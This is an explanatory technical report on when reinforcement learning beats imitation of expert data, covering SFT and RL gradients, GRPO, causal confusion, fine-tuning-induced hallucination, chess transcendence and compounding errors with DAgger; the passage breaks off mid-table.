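# When to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation of expert data

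## Copying an expert and maximizing a score

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of training a machine to act. In imitation learning, someone records what an expert did and adjusts the machine until it does the same in the same situations. In RL, the machine makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use both for robots, games and language models, often one after the other. Imitation learning optimizes for matching the expert and RL for a high score, and on some tasks these goals differ greatly.

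### The vocabulary, on one maths problem

Suppose a language model is given the problem "What is 17 × 24?" It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the situation is the problem plus what the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which here is the model itself. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the expert's actions, here a worked solution such as "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408."

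The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in one attempt. For this problem it is perhaps twenty tokens; for a hard problem with long reasoning it can be tens of thousands. (The count depends on what one calls a step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also describes the setup in which the whole answer is a single action, and then the horizon is one.)

*Reward* is the score for a step or for a finished attempt, and *return* is the total over the attempt. In the maths example, the intermediate steps get a reward of 0 and the final answer gets 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise, so the return is 1 or 0. The *verifier* is the procedure that does the scoring. In this example it only compares a number with an answer key, but verifiers can also check more complex answers. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the model has to put its final formula into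 a Python function. A grader runs that function beside a reference version, typically on five sets of inputs, and gives a reward of 1 only if the outputs agree to within a millionth on all of them. The verifier malfunctioned on 91 of 140,058 graded attempts.

No such program exists for a poem or a summary, so the usual substitute is a *reward model*, a learned verifier usually trained on human judgements. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to score each answer so that the difference between the two scores predicts the raters' choice.

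### The two objectives

*Behaviour cloning* is imitation by ordinary supervised learning. Applied to a language model it goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, π_θ is the policy with those weights, and 𝔼 means an average. D is the collection of demonstrations, x is a problem, y* is the expert's solution, y*_t is its t-th token, and y*_{<t} is everything before that token. An expert token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for whether the solution is right.

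RL maximizes the expected reward J(θ) of the policy's own attempts. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights improves the objective most. The two directions, one above the other:

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

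Both lines contain the term with ∇_θ, which is the change of weights that makes a given token more probable. In the second line, y, without the star, is an attempt that the policy itself produced. A(x,y) is the *advantage*, the attempt's reward minus the policy's average reward on the same problem. If the model solves a problem one time in four, a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training makes the tokens in the correct attempt more probable and those in the wrong one less probable. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes cloning as the special case in which the data are fixed and the advantage is 1 for every token the expert wrote.

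The logarithm in the RL line comes from differentiating the expected reward. For one problem, the expected reward is the sum of π_θ(y|x) r(x,y) over all possible answers y, where r is the reward. Only π_θ depends on the weights, and its gradient is π_θ times the gradient of log π_θ. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore an average over the policy's own attempts, which one can estimate by sampling. This doesn't require differentiating r, so the verifier can be a black box. Subtracting the average reward from r leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one, but makes the estimate much less noisy.

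*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL training, describes a model fine-tuned on thousands of expert web-search traces, hundreds of which included a second search after poor results. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is one anecdote without an error rate, but it illustrates well what a cloning loss can leave out. The model produced output that looked like the traces without learning when to search again.

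### Three actions

In a smaller example, an expert picks each of three actions, A, B and C, with a fixed probability, and each action has its own chance of success.

| Action | Expert's probability | Chance of success | Product | Advantage for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 50% | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | −0.35 |

The products add up to 0.55, so the expert succeeds 55% of the time. Cloning trains the learner towards a perfect copy of the expert, which would have the same success rate. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) explains that SFT minimizes a distance between the expert's distribution and the learner's (the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero only when the two are equal. More demonstrations from the same expert make the estimates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 more precise but don't change the 55%. Always picking the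 expert's most common action succeeds only 50% of the time.

Suppose RL now starts from the copy. The average reward is 0.55, so B has a large positive advantage and the other two are below average. Training shifts probability towards B, which raises the average and lowers A's advantage from −0.05 to −0.30 by the time the policy succeeds 80% of the time. By the end, the policy chooses B nearly every time and has a success rate of 90%. It learned to prefer B entirely from the scores, since nothing in the expert's choices indicated that B was better.

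### Scoring attempts against each other

In the three-action example the average reward was easy to compute. For a language model it has to be estimated for each problem, and the older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to do this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need a second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra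 weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their standard deviation is small. GRPO also uses a clipping rule to keep any single update from moving the policy too far.

### SFT as RL with a peculiar reward

The resemblance between the two gradients goes further than a shared term. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the cloning gradient as an average over the policy's own samples:

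$$\nabla_\theta \log p(y^*) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\,m(y)\cdot\frac{1}{p(y)}\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\right]$$

Here p(y) means π_θ(y|x), the probability that the policy gives to the whole output y. The indicator m(y) is 1 when the sampled output is identical to the demonstration y* and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because the policy produces y* with probability p(y*), and dividing by p(y*) cancels that factor. So SFT is RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word, weighted by 1/p(y).

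Imitation rewards a model only for matching the expert's solution. A model that works out 17 × 24 as 240 + 168 = 408 earns no reward if the expert split the product differently, while a model that copies an expert's mistake earns the full reward. The training signal never compares one way of solving a problem with another, which Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call single-path dependency in *GFT*.

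The weight is more interesting, and I think easier to misread — 

it looks like a flaw, yet it is also what lets imitation teach something new. Suppose the demonstration has twenty tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. The model would then produce the whole solution by itself about once in a million attempts. Plain RL with the same reward would get a signal once in a million tries. SFT multiplies that signal by a million and so learns from the demonstration at once, however improbable it was.

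Wu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both treat the inverse-probability weight as a cause of unstable training and memorization. The identity alone does not establish this, because the huge weight and the tiny sampling probability cancel, and SFT never samples from the policy. Wu and colleagues themselves call the RL reading a theoretical lens. Their experiment is better evidence. They multiplied each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, a one-line change that removes the inverse weight. On five maths benchmarks, the small open model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after the modified version. However, the change also makes the model learn less from tokens it does not yet expect, which are the ones that carry new knowledge.

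*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The paper extracts a separate reward for every token from the fine-tuned model. Models trained further with RL on those rewards beat the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. These rewards are much denser than a match-or-nothing indicator, but they still explain what the expert chose, not how well those choices worked. In the three-action example, a reward inferred from the choices alone would rank A above B.

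SFT can also be derived from RL. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, a simplified GRPO loss splits into ordinary SFT on the model's own correct attempts and a term that makes its wrong attempts less likely. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) drops the second term and gets a gradient of the same form as SFT's, with only the source of the data changed. The two methods are therefore nearly the same mathematically, but differ in who wrote the text and what determines its weight.

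### New attempts and recorded ones

Online RL generates new attempts with the current policy, scores them, updates the policy and repeats. Offline RL learns from a fixed record of attempts and their rewards, whoever made them. Suppose a log holds 1,000 of the expert's choices with their results: 700 times A with 350 successes, 200 times B with 180, and 100 times C with 20. An offline learner can find from this log that B has the highest success rate, without trying anything. Without the results, the log would be a set of demonstrations, useful only for copying. The log contains nothing about a fourth action, D, which the expert never took, but an online learner might try it.

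(Scores are not the only thing one can attach to new attempts: the DAgger algorithm has an expert label the situations that the learner gets into.)

*DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of fresh data in an early comparison of two fine-tuning runs. Both trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters only on correct answers, but one run sampled them from the starting model and the other, the online run, sampled them from the current policy. The two runs did about equally well early in training, and later the online run pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The likely explanation for the similar start is that the current policy is almost the same as the starting model at first. Fresh attempts take a lot of compute, though, because the model has to write out each one in full before the verifier can score it. At scale, Verma reports, this writing takes more compute than the weight updates do. *Supervised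 Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term RL for the online form, which predominates in current work on reasoning models and agents.

### Three conditions

The case for RL depends on three conditions. One is that the experts leave room for improvement. If the expert in the example had always chosen B, copying would have reached 90% straight away, and RL could only have added expense. Verma also recommends imitation for tasks that call for a format, a tone or a fixed procedure, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable.

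Another condition for preferring reinforcement learning is that someone can score the results reliably. Murphy notes that judging an answer is often easier than producing one (the generation-verification gap), which makes this condition easier to meet. Scoring can also fail without any visible sign. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

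Finally, the learner must sometimes score above its own average, because the advantage is zero when all attempts score the same. Verma's search agent at first wrote only malformed queries, so every attempt failed the format check and got the same reward. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed traces got some attempts past the check, and RL could then learn from the differences in reward without any change to the reward function.

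## What a copy inherits from the expert

As the three-action example showed, a perfect copy of one expert does no better than that expert, however many demonstrations it learns from.

### The return of a perfect copy

When several experts supply the demonstrations, the copy learns a mixture of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove what such a mixture earns. Let f_1 to f_k be the experts' policies, f̂ the copy, and R(f) the average reward of a policy f. If every expert answers the same range of situations equally often, the copy's probability for each action is the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so it averages in the same way:

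$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one of the experts does as well as the copy or better.

When demonstrators supply unequal amounts of data, the copy's success rate is the average of theirs, weighted by each one's share of the data. If novices who succeed 30% of the time supply nine tenths of the demonstrations, and a master who succeeds 90% of the time supplies the rest, the copy succeeds 36% of the time, and more data from the novices would lower that rate.

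The obvious remedy is to throw the novices' attempts away and train on the master's tenth. If nobody recorded who was skilled, one can still keep only the attempts that succeeded. In the log from the three-action example, 550 of the 1,000 choices succeeded: 350 of A, 180 of B and 20 of C. A copy of those 550 picks A 64% of the time, B 33% and C 4%, and it succeeds 62% of the time instead of 55%. The general rule is short. Filtering multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success s and rescales, which moves the average success rate from s̄ to

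$$\bar s+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar s}$$

where Var(s) is the variance of s across the expert's choices. If all the expert's actions work equally well, filtering gains nothing. The copy in the example still prefers A, because the expert chose A so often that its lucky half outnumbers all the successes of B. Filtering the same log a second time changes nothing, since only successes remain. (The bounds for imperfect data, and what filtering achieves in practice, come in a later section.)

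Filtering also needs a score for every attempt, which is already part of what RL needs. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the supervised loss does not specify whether its demonstrations come from filtered samples, a long search or a stronger model. In the last two cases, the copy may learn behaviour it would almost never have produced by itself. If no demonstration contains a behaviour, however, the loss gives no signal towards it.

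### Seeing less than the expert

The average is the optimistic case, because it assumes that the learner can see whatever the expert acted on. *RAIL* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for losing nothing. Write o^T for what the teacher observes, o^S for what the student observes and a for the teacher's action. Then a perfect match is possible if

$$p(a\mid o^T, o^S)=p(a\mid o^S)$$

In words, once one knows the student's view, the rest of the teacher's view makes no difference to the action.

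A student that imitates an expert can learn to act randomly when the expert sees something the student can't. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which the student starts in the middle of a corridor of squares, with the goal equally likely to be at the left or right end. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the student sees only the neighbouring squares. To the student, the expert seems equally likely to go left or right, so the best imitation is to choose a direction at random at every step. With ten squares on each side, a student that acts only on its current view takes 81 steps on average to first see an end of the corridor, compared with nine if it kept walking in one direction.

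Every demonstration in this example is optimal, but a student that copies them still performs very badly. The student should explore to find the goal, but the teacher can already see it, so no demonstration includes exploration. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this missing exploration as the reason plain imitation falls short. A learner that gets a reward for reaching the goal quickly can discover that walking straight works better than dithering. Another remedy is to choose a teacher with a more limited view. In the 2020 experiments, students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

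### The brake light

A copy can miss the reason for the expert's action even when that reason is visible, because a recording doesn't mark which part of the scene caused the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the full camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's next action almost perfectly, and the first network learns that rule. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. Because the second network can't see the light, it has to learn when to brake from the pedestrian in front of the car.

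*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains the confusion using probabilities. In the recordings, the probability of braking is close to 1 when the light is on and close to 0 when it is off. Cloning fits these probabilities, but if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, and the learner as "latching" onto the light.

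Testing on more of the expert's recordings does not reveal the fault, because the same correlation holds in them. When de Haan and colleagues added a small symbol for the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong, the cloned policy predicted held-out expert moves better than before but played worse. They also reproduce figures from a driving simulator built on GTA V, where a network with access to the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). When driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

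"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains a single network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then tests different subsets and keeps the one that works best. The subsets can be judged by an expert's labels for selected situations or by the return of each attempt. A policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on gets a poor return the first time a pedestrian steps out, however well it predicted the expert's actions in the recordings.

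### Facts the model does not know

A language model often lacks facts that the expert it imitates has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk on this problem in April 2023, which The Decoder reported. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What was the Han Solo spin-off film called?" with the answer "Solo". If the model already learned this fact in pre-training, the example trains it to answer from facts it has learned; otherwise, the example trains it to answer even when it lacks the facts. The annotator who writes the data cannot tell which is happening.

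Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible outcomes in the second case. The model might memorize this one question and answer, which is harmless but useless, since nobody fine-tunes a model to repeat its training answers. Or it might generalize, and learn to produce something that looks like an answer.

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an earlier post on the same problem, contains the mathematical core of this argument. Let z be what the expert knew and o what both the expert and the learner can see. A perfect copy then acts according to

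$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(z\mid o)\,\pi^E(a\mid o,z)$$

where π^E is the expert's policy and p(z|o) is how likely each z is given o. Sampling from the left side is equivalent to guessing a z and then acting with all the confidence of an expert who had really observed it. Asked for the birth year of an obscure chemist, the copy picks a plausible year and states it in the tone of someone who looked it up. It also asks for help only as often as the expert did, which is too seldom for a learner that knows less.

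Scoring changes the incentive, but only with the right score. Say a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 3, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. If c = 0, it should always guess, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common post-training encourages this guessing by marking "I don't know" as an error. Schulman saw a related weakness in OpenAI's reward model, which predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much. A model that never writes "I don't know" also never gets the reward for it. Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with some SFT first, then using RL to teach the model when to say it.

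One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, the SFT models hallucinated less than the models trained further with RL. Others noted that Goldberg treats the model's stored knowledge as fixed, while ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights and might well store the new fact.

Experiments have since tested the argument. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that hallucination grows with the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data. It also cites an earlier result closer to Schulman's mechanism: when fine-tuned models cannot answer a question, they imitate the responses that were paired with unknown facts in training.

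Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke each training answer into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, already knew them. For each claim, they generated five questions, sampled two answers to each from the base model and had another model compare these answers with the claim. They then built three training sets that differed only in the share of factual claims the base model already knew. All three used the same prompts, and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They had the model trained on each set write biographies of 500 people and checked these against Wikipedia.

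| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw 302 refusals in training, but only the first learned to refuse when it didn't know the answer. This is likely because the refusals in its data matched the gaps in its knowledge, a pattern it could learn, and mixing unknown claims into the other answers destroyed that pattern. This fits Schulman's account well. Making half the claims unknown did as much damage as making all of them unknown. The first model did better mainly by being more cautious, and it made fewer correct statements than either of the others. The test covers one small model and one dataset.

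Goldberg's stronger conclusion, that truthful answering *requires* RL, is less well supported. Becker and colleagues also compared three public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on the biographies. The share of supported claims was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 51.8% after RL on checkable tasks. The stages use different data, so the comparison is rough, and Goldberg counts any method with an external score as RL, which would include the middle stage. With SFT alone, the same base model reached 47.3% when they removed claims outside the base model's knowledge from the training data. Somebody still had to question the model and check its answers, but they can do this while preparing the demonstrations. Training the base model on its own unchecked answers did not help.

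Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different mechanism. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't. Accuracy on other facts it could already recall rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the new facts. To find the cause, they made up places and taught the model which real country each one is in. Some places had city-like names ("Bergadena" is in Greece), and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new places had city-like names and by 0 to 4 points when they had codes.

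If the damage came from a learned habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite similar old ones. But they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their experiment doesn't test Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. Both mechanisms can occur in the same fine-tuning run, and they have different fixes. To reduce overwriting, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the output of an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned the new facts.

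### The thinking that a solution leaves out

The expert's hidden advantage can also be a calculation. Someone who works out 17 × 24 in their head and writes "408" leaves a demonstration that shows no working, so a copy learns to write a three-digit number straight after the question. The equation above still applies, with z as the result of the unseen calculation. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes a demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses the available calculator. A learner with weaker arithmetic also learns to use the calculator rarely, although the learner has the same information about the problem as the demonstrator.

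Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured how much leaving out a step can lower accuracy. They trained a billion-parameter language model on facts about fictional people and places, along with 80,000 answered questions that join two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where X was born?" The test questions joined facts that no single source had covered together. The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it got only 34% of these questions right when it answered directly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it first wrote down the intermediate entity (the country, in this example), it got over 60%. A demonstration that gives only the answer omits the step that makes the question easier. RL on checked answers gives a model the chance to find such steps without anyone writing them down, which a later section covers.

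Occasionally, the purpose of imitation is to leave out the expert's reasoning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes networks that imitate slow algorithms, such as exhaustive solvers. The copy learns the pattern of the answers and skips the search, so it answers in a fixed time and can handle problems far larger than the algorithm practically could.

### How a copy can beat its teachers

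Speed aside, a copy can also be better than every expert it learned from. The main example comes from chess. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, drawn from a database of about a billion. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500, and rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

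The result depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model picks from its own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model copies faithfully, picking each option in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it picks the most probable option nearly every time. At a temperature of 0.001, networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they had learned from, as the averaging proof predicts.

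Lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote. The copy's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its most probable move is the one with the most support among them. Write f̂_max for the policy that always plays this move. As the temperature falls to 0, the copy's policy approaches f̂_max and its reward approaches R(f̂_max). It follows that the copy beats all its sources at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if

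$$R(\hat f_{\max})>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Suppose, for example, that each expert plays the best move 60% of the time and each of eight inferior moves 5% of the time. A copy that reproduces these frequencies also finds the best move 60% of the time, but one that always plays the experts' most common move finds it every time. This works even if the experts are usually wrong, as long as they choose the best move more often than any single wrong one. Abreu and colleagues tested a copy of 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The copy got over 80% right.

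Now suppose the experts share a bad habit. In 20% of positions they all play the same wrong move, and in the other 80% they each play the best move 75% of the time and scatter their errors. Each expert still scores 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75). The most common move is now right in only 80% of positions, and the copy makes the shared mistake in the other 20%. A million more games from the same players would contain the same mistake. A learner scored on its results may discover that the move loses, provided it sometimes tries another. When the most common action is not the best one, voting can make performance worse, as it does in the three-action example.

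In the chess experiment, the network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which fits this picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, they found that stronger players' moves varied less, although they could measure that only in positions that recur often, mostly openings and endgames. The networks are also small and play blindfold, which might be another reason none of them got much beyond 1500. The gain from voting was modest per move. It raised the average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, with gains of more than 5 in some positions, and raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%.

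*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* adds two further ways to beat one's sources, and neither of them needs the experts' errors to be independent. One is for experts to write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions each scores 60%. If nine tenths of the text on each field comes from its specialist, a faithful copy scores 84% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even at a temperature of 1. This escapes the averaging proof because that proof assumed every expert answers every kind of question equally often. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a faithful copy can beat both only if

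$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here r_x(a) is the expected reward of expert a on question x, and g(a|x) is the share of the data on x that comes from a. On the whole, experts who are better on a question must also write more of the data on it. In the paper's simulations, a copy trained on enough such experts came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

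The other way, and the hardest to achieve, is to combine what different experts know, as in the two-step questions above, which no single expert could have answered. The score on those questions rose steadily with the number of worked combinations in the training data, but adding varied rewordings of the individual facts raised it by only 3 points.

In all these cases the data already contained the better answer, as the most popular choice, as the specialist's opinion or in pieces. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework. In the example of the three-action log, neither changing the temperature nor taking a vote will produce action D, because the log doesn't contain it.

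## How small errors grow over a long task

A model that imitated experts perfectly would perform as well as they do on average. In practice, the model also makes mistakes of its own, and over a long task one mistake can reduce performance far beyond the step where it happens.

### Leaving the expert's path

A network can learn to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so hardly any frames show the view from the edge of the road. If the network steers slightly wrong and drifts half a metre, its camera shows a view that the training data barely cover. Its next action is less reliable, so it drifts further. Engineers call this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those a policy encounters in use *distribution shift*.

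A policy's actions determine what it sees next. For example, a language model that writes "17 × 4 = 58" halfway through a solution has to continue from a line that no expert solution contains, and its demonstrations don't show how to notice the mistake and go back. A network that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability per step that the copy picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert visits. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and J is the expected return, then

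$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that an error can spoil.

Take a copy that errs on 1% of steps, and suppose that it never recovers: an error loses that step and all later ones. The copy keeps step t only if it has made no error so far, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

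$$H-\sum_{t=1}^{H}0.99^{\,t}$$

For 100 steps this comes to about 37. If each error costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 1.

| Steps in the task | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Held-out expert recordings cannot distinguish these cases, because the copy agrees with the expert 99% of the time in both. Lowering the copy's error rate to 0.1% reduces the loss over 100 steps without recovery from 37 to about 5.

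### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

The natural remedy is to collect the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
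3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take control on a random fraction of the steps. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the dataset with situations that will never arise under later policies.

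How much this helps depends on *recoverability*, which is a property of the task and the expert. Let Q^E(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then letting the expert finish. The task is recoverable with constant u if, in every situation the learner visits and for every action a,

$$Q^E(s,\pi^E)-Q^E(s,a)\;\le\;u$$

One wrong action then costs at most u, provided that the expert takes over afterwards. If a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in *its own* situations, its return satisfies

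$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;u\,H\varepsilon$$

With u = 1, this gives the table's loss of one step in a hundred. A driver can correct a car that is half a metre off centre in a second or two, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, no driver can recover, so u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger comes within a constant of the linear bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, but only if some available policy can match the expert's actions across all the situations collected.

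Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 frames per round. When they trained only on the expert's own laps, adding more data stopped helping because the laps were very similar and none included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

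In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game ahead. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often walked up to an obstacle and stayed there. Training on more of the planner's games didn't fix this, but DAgger did, because its later rounds included the planner's chosen actions for those positions. DAgger's gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a wrong letter affects only one part of the next input. It got 85.5% of characters correct, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training.

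DAgger needs an expert who can answer many questions about situations they didn't choose. A planning program can do this indefinitely. People find it awkward to name the right steering angle for a car they aren't driving, so later variants let the human expert watch and take over when something goes wrong.

### Counting errors over the whole attempt

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one given at the start of this report, can avoid the quadratic penalty. Instead of starting from an error rate per step and calculating how the errors accumulate, as the classical analysis does, they analyzed the probability that the copy leaves the expert's path at least once during an attempt.

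Adding up the log-probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration gives the log-probability of the whole sequence of choices. Minimizing the loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation on complete attempts. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^E)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

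Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, assumed finite to keep the formula simple. D_H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the copy's distribution over whole attempts differs from the expert's. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, D_H² is at least the probability that the copy ever departs from the expert during an attempt. The copy's shortfall is therefore at most R times the right-hand side, where R is the largest possible return.

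With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, about 3,400 demonstrations keep the chance of any departure from the expert below 1%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. This is consistent with the classical bound because a longer demonstration contains more examples, so the same number of demonstrations gives a lower error rate per step.

That holds only if one network learns from all the steps. With a separate policy for each step, every policy sees just n examples, and the logarithm of the number of possible combinations grows in proportion to H. Write C for the logarithm of the number of policies in the shared case, and C₁ for the same quantity at a single step. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most:

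| | One reward at the end (R = 1) | A reward at every step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all steps | C/n | H·C/n |
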